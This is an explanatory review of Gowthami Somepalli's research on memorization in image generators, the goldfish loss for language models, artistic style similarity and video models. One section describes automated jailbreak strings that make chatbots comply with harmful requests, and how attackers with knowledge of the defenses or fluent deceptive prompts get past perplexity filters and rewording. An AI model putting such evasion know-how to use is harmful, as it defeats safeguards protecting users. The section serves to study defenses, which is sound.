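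*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) gives a single explanation for why duplicates, specific captions and simple images all lead to copying. It counts the independent ways an image can change and still look like something from the dataset. A detailed street scene can change in many ways, a plain logo in only a few. The model memorizes an image when it allows too few of these changes, and copies it exactly when it allows none. Duplicates push the number towards zero, captions add constraints that can lower it but never raise it, and simple images start with a low number.

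This supports the 2023 findings and refines them by separating two problems. The first is ordinary overfitting, in which a model's images can vary in fewer ways than the real data, and more data or a better model can help. The second is that the data themselves may allow very little variation, as when a prompt names one famous painting. Even a perfectly trained model would reproduce the painting, so developers would have to change the data or the way the model generates images.

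Two papers from 2026 give conflicting accounts of which images are most at risk. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that an ideally trained diffusion model would place a small hill of probability on every training image. Where many hills overlap, the model can produce something in between. Where a hill stands alone, the model can only return the image at its centre. In their simplified mathematical model, an image is memorized if

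number of training images × chance that a random image falls close to it < 1

or, in other words, if it should have no close neighbours. Experiments on small photographs and celebrity faces fitted this picture, as isolated images were copied more. When the pair trained models on a mixture of photographs and handwritten digits, the digits were memorized less, although they are far simpler. That complicates the 2023 finding. Simplicity may matter less than whether an image has many others like it.

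Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained models on artificial strings built from common and rare parts, with no string repeated, and the models reproduced the strings made of common parts first. Models trained on 10,000 celebrity faces also reproduced faces with common combinations of features earlier than unusual ones. Removing duplicates therefore does not protect an image whose features are common, which agrees with Somepalli's conclusion that duplicates explain only part of the copying.

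The two teams may have measured different things. Merger and Goldt judged rarity by the distance between images and counted copies from a trained model, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues judged rarity by an image's features and recorded how early the image was copied. Neither experiment used captions, so neither tested the idea that captions act as keys.

### Detecting a copy before it is finished

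The first copying study could detect copies only by comparing finished images with the training data. Newer methods monitor the model as it generates an image. Huang and colleagues measured how much the image changes at each denoising step and used 50 ordinary prompts to establish the normal range. Memorized images tend to produce abnormally large changes. In a test with 500 memorized and 500 ordinary prompts, the method ranked a memorized prompt above an ordinary one more than 99.9% of the time when it used eight attempts per prompt and all the steps. Bringing the process back into the normal range eliminated all copies scoring above 0.5 and added about 0.01 seconds per image. The memorized prompts came from a list of known cases, so the result does not show how well the method handles undiscovered copies.

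In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) addressed false alarms, which become more likely when a detector checks every step. They recorded the highest warning score that each of several hundred harmless generations reached at any step, and set the threshold so that only 5% of them would cross it. The detector caught more than 99% of copies, often well before the image was complete. It needs no prompt, but the team tested it only on a small model without captions and excluded borderline cases with similarity scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

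### The goldfish loss

Language models also memorize, and they can repeat long passages of their training text word for word. Somepalli is the eighth of eleven authors of a paper on preventing this. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the training objective, or loss, which normally rewards a model for predicting every token in a text from the tokens before it. The goldfish loss leaves out some of the tokens:

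loss = − average of log P(token | all earlier tokens), over the tokens that count

The model still receives the omitted tokens as input, but it isn't trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original. The paper's example is a passage of 256 tokens. A model that predicts each memorized token with probability 0.999 reproduces the whole passage 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens were omitted in training and the model predicts those with probability 0.95, it reproduces the whole passage about 1% of the time.

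The gaps must fall in the same places whenever a passage recurs, or the model would learn the missing tokens from another copy. The team let the 13 preceding tokens determine whether to omit the next one, so a news story reprinted on many websites has the same gaps in every copy.

In the most severe test, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, making 100 passes over them. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with the standard loss and none with the goldfish loss, which left out a quarter of the tokens. They also used the goldfish loss to train a smaller model on 2,000 articles, each repeated 50 times among 20 billion tokens of other text. It reproduced the articles hardly more than a model that had never been trained on them.

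Benchmark results stayed about the same, but the model learned from fewer of the tokens it read, so it needed 26.7 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 20 billion. The method also does not hide which texts were in the training data. In the strongest test, an attacker could identify over 60% of the training articles while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 others. The researchers offered no guarantee against extraction and did not test the largest models.

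ML Anthology also lists Somepalli as sixth of thirteen authors on NEFTune (2024), a method that adds noise to a language model's input vectors while fine-tuning it to follow instructions.

### Baseline defenses against attacks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 researchers showed that a program could automatically find text that makes a model comply when added to a request. Somepalli was the fourth of ten authors on an early study of defenses, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). The study adapted ideas from image recognition, where such attacks have a longer history.

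The first defense was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The attack strings were mostly gibberish, so their perplexity was high. The second defense had ChatGPT reword each prompt before the chatbot received it. The third split words into unusual fragments, which may break up the attack string while leaving the prompt readable to the chatbot. The last was adversarial training, in which the team added harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data. They used requests written by people because generating automated attacks during training would have taken too long.

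| Defense | Effect on attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Caught at least 99% on five models | Blocked 6% to 9% of harmless prompts on average |
| Rewording | Success fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna, 96% to 33% on Guanaco and 96% to 88% on Alpaca | Answer quality fell by about 10% to 15% |
| Re-splitting words | Success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and 95% to 52% on Guanaco; no benefit on Falcon | Quality score fell by 4 to 7 points; some models refused fewer plain harmful requests |
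| Adversarial training | Success stayed at 95% to 96% | Quality score fell by 1 to 4 points |

Rewording removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It looks weak on Alpaca only because that model complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. The filter was the most reliable at catching attacks, but it also blocked up to one harmless prompt in ten, which would be unacceptable in a public chatbot. The team suggested passing suspicious prompts to a second defense instead of rejecting them.

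They also tested attackers who knew about the defenses. With full access to the rewording model, an attacker could get the harmful string through intact. The perplexity filter was harder to defeat, because the search programs of the time could not find text that was both natural and effective. The researchers were surprised, since attackers had overcome similar defenses for image classifiers. Their explanation was that searching through text took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image classifier. They concluded that simple defenses might be more useful for language models than for image classifiers, but wrote that the search programs might or might not improve rapidly.

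Attackers soon began using language models to write deceptive requests in fluent prose, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag. Rewording these requests is also less effective, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning that the deception depends on.

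## Artistic style, video models and the move to Adobe, 2023 to 2026

The first copying study left out artistic style because judging it is so subjective. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), a network that compares images by style. The eight researchers released the paper in April 2024 and published a revised version the same year at ECCV, a computer vision conference, as *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They wanted artists to be able to check whether a model imitates them, and users to be able to see whose work a generated picture resembles before using it commercially.

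### Defining style by artist

The team defined style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as its colours, brushwork, composition and perspective. In most of their tests, two images counted as sharing a style if they were by the same artist. A program can check this rule, but it treats a painter's early and late work as one style and assigns different styles to two painters who work almost identically. The team acknowledged that their definition was "not a golden truth" and chose it because they could build a dataset with it.

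The team began with the 12 million LAION images that the first copying study had searched. They kept images whose captions contained at least one tag from a list of 5,600 artists, media and movements, taken from typical Stable Diffusion prompts. They dropped tags with more than 100,000 matches, because these were common words like "picture" and "photograph". They then used SSCD to find near-copies, kept one image from each group and gave it the tags of all the others. This added some missing tags, since many LAION captions leave out the artist's name. The final dataset had 511,921 images and 3,840 tags. The team first called it LAION-Styles and renamed it ContraStyles for the conference. According to the supplement to the conference version of *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, they also screened it for child abuse images and other sexual content, after another study had found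 such material in LAION.

### How CSD learns

CSD starts from CLIP, a network that learned to match web images with their captions. The team trained it further with a loss in two parts. The first part uses the tags. For each pair of images in a batch that have a tag in common, the loss is

tag loss = − log( exp(*s*/τ) ÷ sum of exp(*s′*/τ) )

Here *s* is the similarity between the descriptors of the two images, and the sum runs over the similarities *s′* between the first image and the others in the batch. The loss falls when the matching pair becomes more similar or when the other images become less similar to the first. The constant τ, which the team set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity, so an image with a similarity of 0.8 counts about 7.4 times as much in the sum as one with a similarity of 0.6.

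The second part needs no tags. The program makes two altered versions of each image, and the network learns to give them similar descriptors. Researchers commonly use this method to train networks that recognise objects, and they usually alter the images by blurring them and changing their colours. A network trained that way learns that a dog is still a dog in different colours, so it learns to ignore colour and fine texture, which are a large part of style. Somepalli and her co-authors therefore left out blur and colour changes and used only flips, rotations and resizing, which move the content around but keep the style. They gave this second part a weight of 0.2:

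total loss = tag loss + 0.2 × loss for the two altered versions

Both parts were necessary to improve on CLIP, which matched paintings by artist with 52.2% accuracy without any further training. The smaller of the two CSD models scored 51.8% with the tags alone, 49.1% with the altered images alone, and 56.2% with both.

### Matching paintings to painters

The main test used WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists. The team used about 16,000 of the artworks as queries and looked for the most similar image to each among the remaining 64,000. The larger CSD model found a work by the same artist 64.56% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP at the same size and 36.0% for SSCD. Random guessing would succeed 0.09% of the time. The team did not train CSD on WikiArt, but famous paintings are common on the web, so some of them were probably in its training data.

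Most of CSD's errors were between artists of the same movement. It repeatedly confused Claude Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted impressionist landscapes, and Pablo Picasso with his fellow cubist Georges Braque. These are mistakes under the team's definition, although many viewers would say the paintings share a style.

The team also gave a matching task to 30 untrained people. Each question showed an artwork and four possible matches, only one by the same artist. The participants did worse than every network except SSCD, and CSD did best. Because the right answer depended on who made the picture, the study shows that untrained people are poor at identifying artists, but not that CSD is better than people at judging whether two pictures look alike in style.

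### Which artists can Stable Diffusion imitate?

To measure imitation, the team chose 96 artists and averaged the CSD descriptors of each artist's paintings into a prototype. For each artist, they used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate several pictures from the prompt "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name, and compared these with the artist's prototype. Leonid Afremov and Georges Seurat scored high, and the generated pictures looked like their work. Greg Rutkowski and Ruan Jia, two contemporary artists popular with Stable Diffusion users, scored low.

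After looking through the results, the team suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They called this a hypothesis and did not test it on new artists. These cutoffs are unrelated to the 0.5 threshold in the copying studies, which applies to SSCD scores.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate Rutkowski, Ruan Jia and Amano, but version 2.1 could not. After finishing the test, the team learned of a news report that the training data for version 2.1 excluded Rutkowski's work. From the low scores, they inferred that Ruan Jia, Amano, Wadim Kashin, Anton Fadeev and Justin Gerard had also been left out, or that the developers had removed their styles after training. The scores are the main evidence for these five, but a model might also fail to imitate an artist because it no longer connects the name with the pictures,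 even if they are still in the data.

Style and content are hard to separate for the most famous artists. When the team asked for a painting in the style of Warhol, the model always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and every prompt for Gustav Klimt produced *The Kiss*. A high style score may therefore partly reflect content replication. To reduce this problem, the team also specified subjects, such as a woman reading or a dog asleep. An artist's scores with and without a set subject were highly correlated, which suggests that CSD mostly measures style. However, the model sometimes ignored the subject, producing Thomas Kinkade's usual cottages and gardens when the prompt asked for a woman in his style.

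Among artists the model imitated well, the style of those who had painted a wide range of subjects tended to be preserved better when the subject was a dog (correlation 0.568). In a small test with prompts that named two artists, the one with the higher style score usually dominated the picture, whichever name came first. Picasso and Klimt were an exception, possibly because their scores were close.

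### A weaker result with real prompts

The team next tested whether CSD could trace generated pictures back to the artist named in the prompt. They generated 4,000 pictures for each type of prompt and searched ContraStyles for the closest match to each picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose closest match had the right tag.

| Prompt | CLIP | CSD |
|---|---|---|
| Artist's name only | 22.3 | 24.5 |
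| A woman, in the artist's style | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| A house, in the artist's style | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| A dog, in the artist's style | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Written by users | 6.1 | 5.7 |

CSD's advantage over CLIP was largest when the prompt set an unusual subject. CLIP tends to match pictures by subject, so it would match a picture of a dog with another picture of a dog. On prompts written by users, the closest to ordinary use, CSD did slightly worse than CLIP on this measure and about the same when the team counted the ten closest matches. In the supplement, CSD also beat CLIP on two other image generators, PixArt and Würstchen, but the team did not test users' prompts on them.

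The low percentages may understate how often Stable Diffusion imitates artists. ContraStyles often lacks the right tag and sometimes lists the same artist under two names, so "Van Gogh" and "Vincent Van Gogh" could count as different styles. The team found many pictures that counted as errors despite strikingly resembling their matches in style, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

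The paper contradicts itself on how prompts affect style copying. Of the pictures made from users' prompts, Somepalli and colleagues write that noticeable style copying typically occurs only when the prompt is short and mentions things the artist usually painted. In the conclusion, they write that style copying increases with the complexity of the prompt. Both statements are also in the ECCV version. The table seems to support the first, since prompts with only a name gave the most correct matches, but users' prompts can name several artists, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Neither statement has much support, because the team never varied the length of a prompt while keeping everything else the same.

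### Later tests and a replacement

CSD has become a common way to score style. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) uses it to measure how much a picture's style changes when a method suppresses an artist's style, but warns that the score can also rise because the whole picture has changed. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) compares generated pictures with reference images that have no prominent subject, because a subject can influence CSD scores. It also uses human ratings, since the scores may not fully match what people see.

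Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, examined whether researchers can read a CSD score as an absolute measure of style. He collected 1,799 artworks by 91 artists and calculated for each artist

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − highest median similarity to another artist's works

A negative gap means that an artist's works typically resemble another artist's more than they resemble each other, which was true of 23 of the 91 artists. Eugène Delacroix's works, for example, had a median similarity of 0.372 to each other and 0.455 to Francisco Goya's. Many gaps were close to zero, and only those of Delacroix and the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai stayed clearly negative when Frochte resampled the artworks.

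Delacroix's 0.372 also shows that the marks of 0.5 and 0.8 do not apply to comparisons between two pictures. Somepalli and her co-authors compared each picture with an average of many paintings, which smooths out the differences between individual works. Two real paintings by the same artist can easily score below 0.5.

Frochte found the same problem with CLIP and two other general-purpose networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. SigLIP was slightly better than CSD at telling whether two works were by the same artist. Frochte recommends a correction that lowers the scores of works that lie close to many others, as Goya's do. With the usual method, which averages a picture's similarity over all of an artist's works, 15 artists had a negative gap. The correction reduced this to four. It was less reliable on generated pictures. He trained an image generator to imitate Kyōsai, and CSD placed only 12% of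 the results closer to Kyōsai than to another Japanese artist, Tōshūsai Sharaku. The correction raised this to 78%. For the Victorian painter Frederic Leighton, it raised the share only from 0% to 5%.

A more basic objection is that an artist's name is too coarse a label. In *MegaStyle*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that van Gogh's paintings from a single period can differ noticeably in style. They wrote 170,000 detailed style descriptions with the help of a language model that can read images, and had an image generator apply each description to several subjects. They then trained a replacement for CSD on the resulting 1.4 million pictures. On their own benchmark, the new network found a picture in the same style 87.26% of the time, compared with 45.60% for CSD. This comparison favours the new network because the same generator made both the benchmark and the training pictures.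 On real artworks, the new network scored 85% and CSD 70%, but the test had only 40 queries, so the difference was six queries. The new network also did better on two other sets of generated pictures, so it is probably an improvement, though a smaller one than the first comparison suggests.

Few of these tests use human judgments. *World Editing* (2026) uses them on a small scale, with nine people who had gaming experience judging whether 40 generated textures fitted the art style of a video game. CSD ranked a fitting texture above an unfitting one 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while a rival measure called TPIPS did so 66% of the time. Game textures are very different from the paintings and illustrations used to train CSD, so this result is weak evidence about its accuracy on art.

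### Video models

Somepalli began working on video in 2023, during an internship at Meta AI in New York. According to her CV, she prepared training data and trained a video language model from scratch. Such a model takes in video frames and text, and can describe a video or answer questions about it.

Her paper *CALVIN*, which ML Anthology lists at NeurIPS 2024 with her as first author, is about contextual captions. Video models at the time mostly described what was visible in a clip, and she and her five co-authors looked for ways to train a model to also use the context.

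CinePile, also from 2024, is a set of questions for testing whether models understand long videos, with about 300,000 for training and 5,000 for evaluation. The team used language models to turn human-written descriptions into questions, and people helped check the process. It won a best paper award at a workshop of the CVPR conference. *ARGUS* (2025), by several of the same researchers, evaluates video descriptions for omissions and for hallucinations, where a model describes something that is not in the video. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), Somepalli and five co-authors returned to image generators and used models that can read images to judge where the generators fail.

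### The dissertation and Adobe

The University of Maryland's announcement, *PhD Defense*, gives December 3, 2024, as the date of Somepalli's defense, and her CV lists her doctorate as ending that month. The dissertation, *Understanding Failure Modes of Deep Learning Models* (Somepalli, 2024), combines the studies of copying and style with the earlier work on whether a network can learn the same model twice.

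In her sole-authored abstract, she writes that larger models will not by themselves solve these failures, and that understanding them is "imperative for their safe application and utilization". This remark is about safety in general, and the abstract takes no position on artists' rights. The 2023 paper on the causes of copying, which she wrote with four coauthors, gives a stronger warning, about harm to artists. Somepalli has also spoken about copying at Google DeepMind, TikTok, Cohere and a 2023 workshop on generative AI and law, and in 2024 she went on a podcast to discuss CinePile and models that combine images with text.

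According to her undated CV, as it stood in April 2026, Somepalli has been a research scientist at Adobe Firefly in San Francisco since 2025. She may have left by then. Stackforce's *Gowthami Somepalli*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists her at Adobe from January 2025 to February 2026 and at World Labs from March 2026. Neither company has confirmed this in any source cited here, and the profile also labels her a co-founder, which seems to refer to Poolka. But Somepalli is slow to update her own pages, and still described herself online as a graduate student in June 2026, so the CV is good evidence that she joined Adobe but weak evidence that she is still there.
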